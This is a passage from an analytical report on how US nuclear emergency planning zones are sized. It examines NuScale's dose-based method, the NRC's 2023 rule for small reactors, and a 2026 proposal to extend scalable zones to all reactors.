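| Containment holds | 1 rem in average weather, 5 rem in bad weather | The same |
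| Containment fails | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than 200 rem | 200 rem, with the details withheld |
| Defence in depth | A score for individual accidents | A qualitative review of the whole plant |

The 2022 cut-off equals the one TVA used for accidents with failed containments. The committee explained that the cut-off was meant to capture accidents about as frequent as those in NUREG-0396. NuScale estimated that the total frequency of core damage from equipment failures at full power is about 300 times below the cut-off, so all of those accidents would be excluded. Dropped modules and earthquakes remained as the main accidents that might exceed it, and the staff questioned NuScale most closely about those.

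### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a plant's fence is a quarter of a mile from the reactor and that only two accidents can damage the core. These numbers are invented.

In accident A, the core melts but the containment holds. The accident is expected twice in a million years and would give someone at the site boundary 0.3 rem in average weather and 2 rem in bad weather, so it passes both tests.

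In accident B, the containment fails. Analysts expect this 3 times in 100 million years. If it happens, someone at the fence has a 30 percent chance of receiving more than 200 rem, and the chance falls with distance.

The last three columns of the table give the chance of receiving more than 200 rem after either kind of core damage, calculated with TVA's formula. This chance must be below 0.1 percent at the edge of the zone.

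| Distance from reactor | Chance of more than 200 rem if B happens | Cut-off removes B | B counts, at 3 in 100 million a year | B counts, at 3 in 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 miles (fence) | 30% | 0 | 0.44% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 miles | 10% | 0 | 0.15% | 1.3% |
| 1 mile | 2% | 0 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 1.5 miles | 0.7% | 0 | 0.01% | 0.09% |

Accident B's estimated frequency is below the cut-off of 1 in 10 million, so the applicant leaves it out and the zone ends at the fence. If B is really ten times more frequent, it counts, and the zone has to reach about a mile and a half. Even if the estimate is right, the zone would extend to between half a mile and a mile without a cut-off, as the fourth column shows.

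Tenfold errors are plausible. The 1970s and 1980s estimates for Surry, an operating plant, differed by a factor of nearly five. The 2022 method takes such uncertainty into account. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, applicants must follow NRC guidance on uncertainty so that they do not miss accidents that fall just below the cut-off but have much worse consequences. An analyst who knew that the estimated frequency of accident B could be ten times too low would keep the accident in the analysis, but this does not help with uncertainty that the analyst fails to recognise.

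NuScale could argue that even rare accidents at its plants would be mild. In 2015 it analyzed two accidents in which the release bypassed the containment. It judged them "not credible" and left them out of the zone calculation, but it still estimated the doses and found them well below 200 rem. If that holds for a real plant, the cut-off for rare accidents would make little difference to the 200 rem test.

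### Dropping a module

In March 2019 the NRC staff sent NuScale five questions, which NuScale (2019) reprinted with its replies. One was about dropped modules. NuScale applied a strict test of 1 to 5 rem to accidents in which the containment held and a looser test of 200 rem to those in which it failed. The staff wrote that this made sense for large plants, because accidents with failed containments are rarer. But a NuScale containment moves with its reactor during refuelling, so the most likely core damage accident could also be one in which the containment fails. The staff expected NuScale to apply the stricter test to that accident.

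The choice of test makes a large difference. If dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, a release that gives 200 rem a quarter of a mile away still gives 1 rem more than eight miles away. (This is a rough comparison, because the 200 rem test counts only the acute dose.)

NuScale replied that its PRA covered three kinds of module drop. In two, crews had already taken the module partly apart, and the fall might break some fuel, but the fuel would stay cooled. In the third, a complete module ended up on its side on the pool floor. NuScale had pessimistically assumed that this would breach the containment and damage the core, so the 200 rem test applied to that accident.

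NuScale then argued that the 1978 task force had done the same. It said the calculations behind NUREG-0396 had compared every accident beyond the design basis with 200 rem, whatever happened to the containment, and that the distinction between more and less severe melts was "simply for ease of discussion". On this reading, a limit of 1 to 5 rem for any core melt was stricter than the original.

This is hard to reconcile with NUREG-0396, which compared doses from core melts with both the Protective Action Guides and 200 rem. In slides from July 2021, the NRC staff cited the report's appendix, which states that "less severe core-melt accidents should be considered for Protective Actions". The staff reserved the 200 rem comparison for more severe core melts.

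The task force also divided the two groups differently. Its less severe group included melts in which the core sank through the containment floor, so the stricter test applied to some accidents in which containment failed. NuScale puts every accident with a failed containment in the more severe group, which has the looser test. A dropped module might release little because it would be lying under water, and a small release would easily pass the 200 rem test even if the dose exceeded 1 rem beyond the site boundary.

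The 2018 version partly dealt with this problem by requiring the applicant to apply both tests if it was unclear whether the containment would hold. NuScale gave a dropped module as its example. The 2022 version still sorts accidents by the state of the containment, so whether a dropped module faces the stricter test depends on how sure the applicant is that the containment would break.

### Earthquakes

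In its 2018 method, NuScale treated earthquakes differently from every other hazard. Its plant is designed to shut down safely after shaking of 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. The applicant had to show with 95 percent confidence that shaking 1.67 times as strong, about 0.84 g, had no more than a 5 percent chance of damaging the core. If the plant passed, the applicant left earthquakes out without estimating how often they would damage the core.

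The staff objected that every structure in the design would pass. But the earthquake damage frequencies that NuScale had estimated elsewhere in its certification application were high enough for earthquakes to count under the threshold for other hazards.

In its 2019 reply, NuScale gave three reasons for its approach:

- Estimates for the strongest earthquakes extrapolate from about 300 years of reports and are very uncertain below a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year.
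- An earthquake strong enough to damage the plant would also wreck roads, bridges, shelters and communications, so a prepared evacuation plan would work much less well than an improvised national response.
- The NRC had never considered earthquakes when it set zones. Plants with very different earthquake risks all had ten miles.

Uncertainty in the frequency estimate is a poor reason for leaving earthquakes out, since the true frequency could as easily be higher as lower. Fukushima is evidence against the second point, because most residents of the nearest towns left within hours despite the earthquake damage, while the improvised evacuation beyond the planned zone went worse.

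The last point is correct, but it does not apply to NuScale's method. The task force started from a core that had already melted, so it did not matter whether an earthquake or a broken pipe was the cause. Applicants who exclude accidents based on frequency have to estimate how often each cause would occur.

In Revision 2, submitted in August 2020, NuScale proposed leaving out any earthquake expected less than once in 100,000 years. In the July 2021 slides, the NRC staff warned that this would create a "risk gap", because the threshold applied to the frequency of the earthquake, while the cut-off for other accidents applied to the frequency of core damage. For example, an earthquake that happens once in 200,000 years and has a 10 percent chance of damaging the core would cause core damage once in 2 million years. That is five times as often as the cut-off allows, but the applicant would ignore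 it. NuScale's main justification was a study of one spent fuel pool, which the staff considered irrelevant to accidents in an operating reactor.

Revision 3 has a new earthquake threshold, which NuScale withholds from the public. It may be the most important number in the method, because the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards expected earthquakes to dominate the risk from a NuScale plant. The staff saw the threshold and measured the risk gap that it left. They accepted it only for sites where the expected shaking is within the limits of the certified design, and only if the plant is as strong as NuScale calculated. The applicant must demonstrate both conditions when it applies for a licence and again for the finished plant, before loading fuel.

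### Several modules and several layers

The modules share a pool, a building, a crane and some support systems. The 2018 version of the method required the applicant to look for ways an accident could affect more than one module, such as a loss of outside power, a fire or flood, a defect common to the same valve in several modules, or operators having too many modules to deal with at once. The applicant did not have to consider unrelated failures that happened to occur in several modules together, which is reasonable because such coincidences would be extremely rare.

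Deciding which failures are unrelated is harder. In NuScale's example, a loss of direct-current power starts the emergency cooling in all 12 modules at once. NuScale did not treat cooling failures in several modules as linked merely because the same event had started the cooling in all of them. But 12 sets of identical valves would have to open on the same day, after the same maintenance, and any weakness they shared would show up in all of them. The method covers shared defects only if analysts identify them.

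The 2018 version also counted frequencies per module. An accident with a frequency just below a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for each module could happen more than once in a million years at a plant with 12 modules. Each accident would involve only one small core, which limits the harm, but people living nearby are exposed to the risk from all the modules.

To check that accidents were as rare as the PRA suggested, the 2018 version graded some of them on five layers of defence, from preventing the first failure to limiting a release after the containment had failed. For example, an accident got a high grade for timing if it took at least eight hours to damage the core and a low grade if it took less than an hour. An applicant could leave out an accident with a low grade on one layer if it had high grades on at least two others.

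This was a weak check because many of the grades came from the PRA. The first layer's grade depended entirely on how often the starting event would occur, and the third's on two core damage probabilities. If the PRA was wrong, these grades could be wrong in the same direction. The last layer's grade reflected the frequency of large releases and the building around the modules, but not evacuation or sheltering. NuScale compared this layer with the fourth layer in the NRC's guide, which does include the ability to shelter or evacuate people.

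The staff thought some of the low grades were too lenient for a new reactor. NuScale answered that it had set them low on purpose because a low grade would tend to bring an accident into the calculation. It added that the grading was a substitute for formally establishing the quality of the PRA, which applicants would now have to do anyway, and suggested deleting the grading entirely. By 2022 only a qualitative review of the plant's defences remained.

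The NRC does not think a site-boundary zone removes a layer of defense. The commissioners wrote in the Clinch River decision that emergency planning would be "appropriately scaled" to the hazard, as NuScale pointed out in 2022. This argument works if the hazard analysis is correct. But if the layer exists in case the analysis is wrong, its size needs some other basis.

### How far to trust very low frequencies

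Operating experience cannot confirm an accident frequency as low as 1 in 10 million per year. If reactors of one type run for a total of N years without an accident, the accident frequency is below about 3/N per year with 95 percent confidence. To show that an accident is rarer than the cut-off, NuScale modules would have to run for a combined 30 million years without one, while all the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000.

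Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the failure rates of parts, which engineers can measure. The method works well when the failures are independent, and much less well when they share a cause. Suppose a valve fails to open once in 1,000 attempts. Two independent valves would both fail once in a million attempts. If one failure in 20 comes from a cause that disables both valves, such as a manufacturing fault or a maintenance error, they would both fail about once in 20,000 attempts, which is 50 times as often. Analysts include shared causes in their models, but for a new type of valve they have to use rates from older equipment.

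The staff asked NuScale how its thresholds allowed for the uncertainty of an unbuilt plant. NuScale replied that an applicant would have to show that its PRA was good enough, but that a new design could not meet two of the usual expectations, because it would have no operating experience and no finished plant for analysts to walk through. In 2021 the staff were still asking how applicants would make up for these gaps and for the lack of operating procedures.

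NuScale remarked in 2018 that an event expected once in a billion years is far less likely than "civilization ending, catastrophic events such as meteor strikes". The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because astronomers estimate impact rates from craters and sky surveys, while the frequency of a reactor accident comes from a model of a reactor that has not been built yet. The chance that the model is missing something is much higher than one in a billion, and that chance largely determines the accident's actual likelihood.

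NuScale was overconfident in 2018 when it wrote that its analysts had found no "physically credible" way for an accident to break the containment from inside. The staff pointed out that NuScale had recently removed such phrases from its certification application to acknowledge the uncertainty. NuScale changed the wording and added that applicants must use the latest analysis and include containment failures from any cause. The staff also had NuScale require applicants to look for accidents that could release a harmful amount of radioactive material without damaging the core. Both changes made the list of accidents more complete, though no review can show that nothing is missing.

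NuScale also argued that its thresholds were far stricter than the NRC's safety goals, which allow core damage once in 10,000 years and a large release once in a million years. But the goals limit the combined frequency of all accidents, while the cut-off applies to each accident separately.

Sabotage has no frequency to compare with a cut-off, so NuScale addressed it separately by pointing to the plant's design. The plant has fewer safety systems to attack, most of the important parts are below ground, and cooling does not depend on operators, electricity or added water. Attackers therefore could not melt the core just by cutting the power, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. New plants must also be able to keep the core cooled or the containment intact after a large airliner hits them. However, NuScale's argument covers only the attacks that designers had in mind, and it does not include the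 dose from a successful attack.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, raised broader objections to small reactors in his 2013 report *Small Isn't Always Beautiful*. He argued that passive cooling might not work in conditions worse than the designers had planned for, that emergency crews could find it harder to reach a reactor below ground, and that several small reactors could pose a greater risk than one large one. NuScale's pool partly addresses these objections, since water already surrounds the modules and no one has to reach them for at least three days after a design-basis accident. But the pool does not resolve his concern about conditions outside the design, which are the main reason for having an offsite plan.

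### The committee's letter

The NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of Revision 3 in August 2022. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed it at two meetings and wrote to the NRC on 19 October. The committee found the method technically adequate and broadly consistent with NUREG-0396, and recommended that the staff issue the evaluation. The next day NuScale (2022) announced that the committee had validated NuScale's method.

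The approval covers only the method for calculating a zone. A buyer still has to do the calculation for a specific plant and site and submit it to the NRC. The staff attached eight conditions to the approval, including some on earthquakes.

The method also covers only NuScale's designs. In Revision 2, the company had extended it to all advanced reactors with little change to the content. The NRC staff pointed out that core damage frequency means little for some reactors with other fuels and coolants. They also noted that some reactors have no conventional containment, so applicants could not sort their accidents by whether containment held. NuScale (2021) narrowed the scope to small water-cooled reactors, and then in Revision 3 to its own designs. To qualify, a plant must have no more than 12 small modules, partly submerged in a below-ground pool. It must also withstand earthquake shaking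 of 0.5 g and stay cooled for 72 hours without power or operators.

The committee also said that for the first real application, the staff should rigorously check whether the PRA was complete, because NuScale had not finished several potentially important safety items when the NRC approved its design. Close to the reactor, especially within a mile, the shape of the buildings and the physical form of the release could matter more than distance. Standard dose calculations are therefore least reliable where a site-boundary zone would end. The committee planned to review the first application itself.

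The letter ended with a reminder that prudent emergency planning is "a matter of applying the principle of defense in depth". Earlier, it noted that the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2013 paper, on which NuScale had built its method, called for a certified offsite all-hazards plan and for planning that could expand beyond the zone. NuScale's 2018 version only expected local governments to have an all-hazards plan, which neither the NRC nor FEMA would review.

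### The Utah project and the larger design

Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of community-owned utilities, planned to build the first NuScale plant at the Idaho National Laboratory by 2030. In January 2023 the NRC certified NuScale's original 50-megawatt design (160 megawatts of heat), making it the first certified SMR design. That November, NuScale and the utilities cancelled the project after its estimated cost had risen from $3.6 billion to $9.3 billion. Emergency planning was not the reason, and a cheaper emergency plan would not have offset an increase that large. The cancellation also removed the most likely first test of the sizing method.

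NuScale had already moved on to a larger version, the US460, which the NRC approved in May 2025. Its modules each produce 77 megawatts of electricity from about 250 megawatts of heat, and a standard plant has six of them. The approved sizing method allows for variants of the original design, and the US460 seems to be one.

The extra power weakens the argument from size a little. A 250-megawatt core holds about 7 percent of a large plant's radioactive material, up from 5, so by the same rough calculation the distance equivalent to ten miles at a large plant grows from 1.4 miles to 1.8. The new module is also just too big for the 1980 rule, which allowed case-by-case zones only below 250 megawatts of heat. That limit would have been a serious obstacle, but the NRC replaced it with a dose test for new small reactors before approving the US460.

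## The 2023 rule on emergency preparedness for small reactors

On 16 November 2023 the NRC published a rule that lets developers of small or unconventional reactors calculate how far their emergency planning zone needs to reach. They need offsite emergency plans only if the zone extends past the site boundary. Before the rule, TVA needed exemptions to propose a smaller zone at Clinch River, and NuScale needed approval for its own sizing method. Section 50.33(g)(2) of the NRC's regulations defines the zone, and section 50.160 lists what the emergency plan must contain. Developers can still use the older rules, which set a ten-mile zone and 16 planning standards.

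### Eight years of drafting

In 2011 NRC staff told the commissioners that they planned to size the emergency zones of small reactors by dose and expected the industry to work out the detailed calculation. The Nuclear Energy Institute proposed a method in a December 2013 white paper, which NuScale built on. The NRC discussed the paper but never endorsed it. On 29 May 2015 the staff asked the commissioners for permission to write a rule. They argued that the need for emergency planning depends on the offsite dose if a severe accident occurs, however unlikely that is. The commissioners agreed in August, shortly after the institute sent the NRC its own rewording of the planning standards.

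The NRC also wanted a general rule because exemptions are decided one applicant at a time, which makes outcomes hard to predict and gives the public little chance to comment. The designs varied too much for the NRC to calculate their releases itself, so it wrote a general method for sizing the zone and left each applicant to apply it.

The NRC published the proposed rule on 12 May 2020 and extended the comment period to 25 September because of the pandemic. On 3 January 2022, the staff sent the final version to the commissioners, who approved it 19 months later.

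### Two tests for a zone

Under section 50.33(g)(2), the emergency planning zone is the area in which both of these statements are true:

- **The dose test.** The projected dose to the public exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours, "considering accident likelihood and source term, timing of the accident sequence, and meteorology".
- **The prompt-action test.** Predetermined, prompt protective measures are necessary. Officials would have to shelter or evacuate people on the strength of plant conditions, without waiting for measurements.

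An applicant works through them in order:

1. It calculates the dose at each distance. If the dose beyond the fence never exceeds 1 rem, no offsite zone is necessary.
2. If the dose does exceed 1 rem offsite, the NRC presumes that people there need prompt measures. The applicant can try to show otherwise, by proving that officials would have enough time to decide what to do once the accident had begun.
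3. If the NRC accepts that argument, the plant again needs no offsite zone. If it does not, the zone covers the area where the dose exceeds 1 rem, and local officials help fit its edge to roads, terrain and county lines.

An applicant can therefore end up with no emergency planning zone, even on its own land. In *Final Rule*, the paper requesting the commissioners' approval, Dorman (2022) explained that the staff noticed this only while drafting. They changed the text so that a plant without a zone would not need an exemption from the requirement to describe one. In practice, such a plant has nearly the same duties as one whose zone ends at the site boundary.

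The 2020 proposal had only the dose test. The staff added the prompt-action test because some commenters objected to relying on a single dose formula. Commissioner Jeff Baran welcomed the addition but asked the staff to replace the "and" joining the two tests with "or" (Baran 2023, *Commissioner Baran's Comments on SECY-22-0001*). The table shows what the change would have done.

| Dose above 1 rem offsite? | Prompt measures needed there? | Rule as published | Rule with "or" |
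|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No offsite zone | No offsite zone |
| Yes | Yes | Offsite zone | Offsite zone |
| Yes | No | No offsite zone | Offsite zone |

The table omits the combination of a low dose and a need for prompt measures because the NRC considers it impossible. The two versions differ only for a plant that could release a lot of radioactive material slowly. Baran saw the prompt-action test as an extra safeguard, but a condition added with "and" cannot enlarge a zone and may shrink it. The NRC defends the test by saying that the zone's only purpose is to mark where people need protection arranged in advance, and that a plant without a zone must still be able to recommend protective measures.

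### The ten-hour example

The rule does not specify how many hours are enough. The NRC gives one example, from a 1988 rule on low-power testing, the stage at which a new plant loads its fuel and runs far below full power. The analysis for that rule found that ten hours between the start of an accident and a major release gave state and local organisations reasonable time to respond without predetermined measures.

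The example applies only loosely to other cases because the analysis relied on accidents being much less likely and much less harmful during low-power testing than at full power. A reactor that failed slowly after years at full power would allow the same ten hours, but it would contain far more radioactive material.

Fukushima Daiichi would probably pass on timing alone, because its largest release over land came on the fourth day. Yet officials could not find a hospital for the Futaba patients within three days. An applicant also has to show that the plant can assess an accident and notify officials in time. Fukushima Daiichi had lost power and could do this only in part.

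So the number of hours available is of little use without an estimate of how long an evacuation would take, and the rule requires that estimate only from plants that already have an offsite zone.

### The calculation in the NRC's guide

The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors* (2023), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.242, describes an acceptable calculation in Appendix A. Regulatory guides are not binding, so applicants may propose other methods.

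The applicant starts with the accidents in the plant's safety analysis, including some more severe than the safety systems are required to handle. For each accident, it estimates the source term, then uses weather data to model how the plume spreads. It calculates the 96-hour dose to someone who neither shelters nor leaves. Finally, it combines the results, using each accident's frequency, to find the chance that the dose exceeds 1 rem at each distance.

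Applicants may leave an accident out because it is too unlikely or too slow. Slow accidents include those in which the release starts early but people would not need protection until later. The NRC gives no frequency cut-off, but it limits how applicants may use one:

- If the average estimate of an accident's frequency is below the cut-off but the upper end of the uncertainty range is above it, the applicant should consider including the accident.
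- The list of accidents should cover outside causes such as earthquakes, accidents that affect several modules, and every source of radioactive material that could call for prompt action.
- The applicant should keep the excluded accidents in its results and use them to check for "cliff edge effects", where a slightly rarer accident would be far worse.

The uncertainty check improves on a cut-off alone, but like the check in NuScale's method, it covers only the uncertainty that analysts recognise.

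The guide is vaguer about how low the chance of exceeding 1 rem must be at the edge of the zone, saying it should be "consistent with" the 1978 curves. It notes that the task force followed those curves down to a probability of 0.1 percent, given a core melt, to find where large doses became much less likely. But on the same curves, the chance of exceeding 1 rem at ten miles was about 30 percent. An applicant held to 0.1 percent for that dose would face a test 300 times stricter than the one the ten-mile zone met. TVA applied the 0.1 percent limit only to doses above 200 rem.

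The size of the zone also depends on whether the applicant compares the chance of exceeding 1 rem after a melt or the chance per year. The hypothetical reactor that releases as much as a 1970s plant but melts only once in 2 million years would produce doses after a melt that match the 1978 curves, so by the first comparison it needs a ten-mile zone. But even if a person at the fence were certain to exceed 1 rem after a melt, their chance of doing so would be only 1 in 2 million a year. The 1978 figure at ten miles was 1 in 67,000 a year, so by the second comparison the zone could end at the fence.

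The guide's description of the 1978 figures favours the comparison that assumes a melt has occurred, but the guide also tells applicants to discuss the combined effect of accident frequency and weather. The 2023 rule allows smaller zones without setting the cut-off that Thompson had wanted the agency to settle first, so NRC reviewers will have to choose between the two approaches case by case.

### Accidents that count

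The 2020 proposal based the dose on "a spectrum of credible accidents for the facility". After commenters asked what "credible" meant, the staff replaced the phrase with the list of considerations, which begins with accident likelihood. They reasoned that the safety analysis already determines which accidents are credible and that this is not a question for emergency planners.

The old phrase was unclear and, like the Nuclear Energy Institute's "maximum credible accident" of the 1990s, had an unstated frequency cut-off. The new text at least makes clear that likelihood counts, but it also completes a shift that began with the staff's 2015 paper. That paper based planning on the dose if a severe accident occurs, the 2020 proposal on the dose from credible accidents, and the final rule on a dose that already takes likelihood into account.

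The deletion also makes the emergency plan depend more openly on the plant's own safety analysis. The NRC reviews the two separately, but its review of the plan starts from the accidents it accepted in reviewing the safety analysis. If that analysis misses a way for the plant to fail, neither the design nor the emergency plan will account for it. A zone of fixed size does not have this weakness, because its size does not depend on which accidents the analysis includes.

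### A limit per module

The rule defines a small modular reactor as one that produces up to 1,000 megawatts of heat "per module". The NRC added "per module" after a commenter pointed out that the proposed limit could apply to either a module or a whole plant. The NRC already applied the limit to each module when it set annual fees.

A site can therefore hold as much reactor power as a large plant and still use the rule. Four BWRX-300 reactors, the type TVA has chosen for Clinch River, would produce about 3,500 megawatts of heat, roughly the output of one large reactor. For reactors cooled by anything but ordinary water, the rule has no upper limit on power, and the NRC notes that their power could range "from low to very high".

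The NRC can reply that the power limit only determines who may use the calculation. A powerful plant must still pass the dose test, and it will fail if its release would be large enough. That is a fair answer if the calculation includes accidents that affect several modules at once. Under the guide, applicants should consider such accidents, but the rule does not mention them. New Jersey's commenters wanted the rule to cover sites with several reactors, and Baran agreed.

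The NRC left large water-cooled reactors out of the rule because they already had a working set of rules and their owners had shown no clear interest in changing it, a reason that held for less than three years. It did not argue that the method would fail for these reactors. If the dose test is what justifies a smaller zone, their exclusion is hard to justify.

### What ends at the fence

Plants that use the new rule show their readiness mainly through drills. Each quarter the operator lists performance objectives, which it might score as the percentage of tasks staff carried out correctly, and it keeps the records for two years. The NRC argues that this tests what people can do, whereas the older rules focus on maintaining plans and procedures.

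The objectives cover the plant's own staff. What the operator and its neighbours must do beyond that depends on where the zone ends.

| Requirement | Zone extends offsite | Zone ends at the fence, or no zone |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and classify the accident, and try to end it | Yes | Yes |
| Notify organisations with a role in the response | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend protective measures to officials if conditions warrant | Yes | Yes |
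| Familiarise outside responders with the site | Yes | Yes |
| State, local and tribal radiological plans | Yes | No |
| System for alerting the public | Yes | No |
| Evacuation time estimate | Yes | No |
| Ability to project doses offsite | Yes | No |
| Local responders' part in radiological drills | Yes | No |
| FEMA findings on the offsite plans | Yes | No |

Oddly, the requirements in the right-hand column say that the operator must be able to recommend protective measures to officials, but it does not have to be able to project the doses on which a good recommendation would depend. It must still measure any release, and a competent operator would probably project the doses anyway.

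Local police, firefighters and ambulance crews would still come to the plant. The operator may let state and local bodies join its drills if they ask. Even plants with an offsite zone can propose their own time limit for notifying officials, instead of the 15 minutes that existing plants have, and the rule does not set how often plants with such a zone must hold exercises.

### All-hazards planning again

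The rule drew many objections, but the dispute was fairly narrow. Baran reported that FEMA and state response agencies were comfortable with a zone smaller than ten miles, scaled to the design. They objected to a zone with no offsite part, because it would leave local responders with only all-hazards planning. FEMA had made the same argument about the Clinch River site.

New Jersey argued that general emergency plans do not address the particular problems of a radiological accident, and that it would be imprudent to assume officials could scale them up. The Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, a group of state officials whose 1976 request led to the ten-mile zone, doubted that state and local bodies would have the necessary expertise. Both also wanted to keep the schedule of exercises. New Jersey wanted this partly so that officials would already know the people they had to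 work with in an emergency.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards shared part of this concern in November 2021, a year before it endorsed NuScale's method. It noted that new commercial reactors have less operating experience than research reactors, the main precedent for very small zones, and that owners run them differently. It recommended that the rule not exclude FEMA from reviewing emergency plans, whatever the size of the zone.

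The NRC replied that every state has an emergency management organisation with general abilities that are not specific to radiation, and that national training and coordination programmes had strengthened those abilities. It added that small zones do not reduce FEMA's own authority to help states prepare. On this basis it found "reasonable assurance", the legal standard for a licence, without a finding from FEMA.

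The NRC's strongest evidence is the dose calculation, as at Clinch River. For a large release, it expresses confidence in state organisations but cites no exercise or past accident in which a community without a radiological plan handled a serious release well.

Baran proposed a compromise in which a commercial reactor could have a site-boundary zone only if the NRC, FEMA and the host state each found in writing that offsite organisations near the site could respond effectively to a severe accident. This would have tested the claim about all-hazards planning separately for each community. It would also have let states veto the smallest zones, and Seabrook had shown how a state could use such power against a reactor it did not want. A veto under Baran's proposal would have done less damage, because the developer could still have planned for a larger zone.

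### Food and water

Plants that use the rule do not need a fifty-mile ingestion zone. Their emergency plans must instead describe the federal, state and local resources that could be used to find contaminated food and water and keep them off the market. This requirement applies even when the plume zone ends at the site boundary.

The NRC argues that the fixed zone dates from the 1970s, when the country had few means of tracing contaminated food. The country now has federal monitoring teams and laboratories that states can call on. Officials can also tell farmers to put animals on stored feed before anyone has analysed a sample. As evidence, the agency cites three outbreaks in which authorities recalled products without having drawn a zone beforehand: bacteria in spinach in 2006, salmonella in eggs in 2010 and fungal meningitis in 2012.

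Baran, quoting FEMA, answered that all three products had already reached the public and had caused injuries and deaths. This seriously weakens the examples, because the contamination was discovered because people fell ill. Radioactive iodine in milk would make nobody ill within weeks, so authorities would have to look for it. But unlike the investigators of the contaminated spinach, they would know when and where the release happened, and instruments can detect iodine in tiny amounts.

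Timing is the harder problem, because the NRC treats contaminated food as a concern for later in the response, lasting weeks or months, while iodine reaches cows' milk within a day or two. Advice to use stored feed would need to go out almost at once, to farmers already identified. However, a fifty-mile zone does look excessive for plants whose releases would be small, since few farms would be affected. A shorter fixed distance would have met both concerns, but the NRC dropped the fifty-mile zone without setting a smaller one.

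### Savings, comments and votes

The NRC estimated that the rule would save the industry and the agency a net $7.98 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year, or $14.9 million at 3 percent. Even the larger figure is less than 0.2 percent of the $9.3 billion that NuScale's Utah project was expected to cost when it was cancelled. The NRC thought predictability was the greater benefit but did not estimate its dollar value. Developers may also gain access to sites near towns and factories.

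The agency counted no loss of public protection from the rule. It reasoned that officials would act at similar expected doses under the old and new rules, so the public would receive similar doses. This does not follow, because people's doses also depend on how quickly officials can act once they expect doses to reach that level, and offsite plans are meant to speed up that response.

The proposed rule drew 2,212 submissions, of which 2,087 were form letters, some with minor additions. NRC staff found 649 distinct comments in the whole set. The Department of Energy strongly supported the proposal, as did the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit founded by environmental organisations, universities and investors. The Alliance's *Comments in Support of New Alternative Emergency Preparedness Requirements* (2020) also backed the draft guide. When the rule passed, the Breakthrough Institute's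 *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Moves Forward on Emergency Preparedness* called it logical because the NRC already had scalable rules for gas-cooled, research and test reactors.

The commissioners approved the proposed rule by three votes to one on 17 December 2019, the day they authorised the Clinch River permit. Baran dissented. In *No emergency planning zones for SMRs?* (Baran, 2020), he began his objection by pointing out that the NRC had required planning zones around nuclear plants for forty years. In April 2023 he voted to approve the final draft, subject to his changes, but he had left the commission by the time it affirmed the rule on 14 August. The four commissioners then serving, Christopher Hanson, David Wright, Annie Caputo and Bradley Crowell, all approved it, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator OKs SMR emergency preparedness rule*.

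The published rule took effect on 18 December 2023 and contains none of Baran's changes. Section 50.160 has hardly changed since. In July 2026, the eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors*, the government's continuously updated copy of the regulation, showed only one amendment, from that March, which linked the section to a new set of licensing rules called Part 53.

### How far likelihood decides the result

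The NRC calls the rule "consequence-oriented", meaning that the possible consequences of a range of accidents determine how much planning a plant needs. It also calls the rule "risk-informed" and notes that its rules for other nuclear facilities consider likelihood too. A consequence-oriented rule can still take likelihood into account, and how much likelihood matters depends on the reactor.

A reactor's size alone can justify an emergency planning zone that ends at the site fence, but only if the reactor is very small. The rough scaling by power and distance that gives a 1.4-mile zone for one of NuScale's original modules gives a quarter of a mile for a reactor of about 13 megawatts of heat, and about 4.4 miles at the rule's limit of 1,000 megawatts. Operating American research reactors, the precedents the Breakthrough Institute had in mind, range from 5 watts to 20 megawatts, so their small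 zones follow more or less from their size.

Such a reactor needs another basis for shrinking its zone from 4.4 miles to the fence. Some designs may hold radioactive material in the fuel at any temperature they can reach, and an applicant who shows that the worst possible release is small does not need accident frequencies. The guide allows this approach for facilities that base their analysis on a single worst case. Another possible basis is a release that would start late enough to satisfy the prompt-action test.

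Under the 2023 rule, the size of the emergency planning zone for a water-cooled reactor of several hundred megawatts with an ordinary containment will usually depend on estimates of how often accidents will happen. Such a containment can fail in some accidents, and a failure would probably carry doses above 1 rem well past the site fence. The zone can end at the fence only if the applicant excludes those accidents as too rare, or gives them so little weight that they barely affect the overall dose estimate. The 1978 task force had declined to base the zone's size on accident likelihood.

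Baran had objected that the 2020 proposal was "risk-based rather than risk-informed", meaning that a risk calculation alone would determine the zone's size, when it should be one consideration among several. The guide partly addresses this objection, because applicants must check the accidents they excluded and confirm that the plant still has adequate defence in depth. But it does not specify how much larger the zone should be if an excluded accident turns out to be severe.

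## The 2026 proposal to open scalable zones to all reactors

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to review and rewrite its regulations. The order called for safety assessments that focus on "credible, realistic risks".

The NRC responded with a series of proposed rules. The one that covers emergency planning, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, came out on 1 July 2026. It combines 17 measures, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. It would let every reactor, including the large plants now running, use the scalable planning that the 2023 rule reserved for small and unconventional ones. The proposed rule carries out three instructions from the order, none of which mentions emergency planning. The NRC added the subject during its wider review.

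The proposed changes will not take effect until the commissioners adopt a final version. Their chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters in July that they would consider one around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In August, Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date.

### What the industry had asked for

The NRC left large water-cooled reactors out of the 2023 rule partly because their owners had shown no clear interest in joining. The owners showed that interest within fifteen months. In a letter of 10 February 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) asked for four changes to emergency planning, which it explained to NRC staff at a meeting that June. *Summary of June 4, 2025, Meeting Between the Nuclear Energy Institute Representatives* (Otto, 2025) records the discussion. The table compares the four requests with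 the 2026 proposal.

| NEI's request in 2025 | The NRC's proposal in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let large plants size their zones by the 2023 rule's tests | Allows this, and expects most zones to fall between 2 and 10 miles |
| Check a change to the plan for lost effectiveness only if it affects the most important planning standards | Adopts this |
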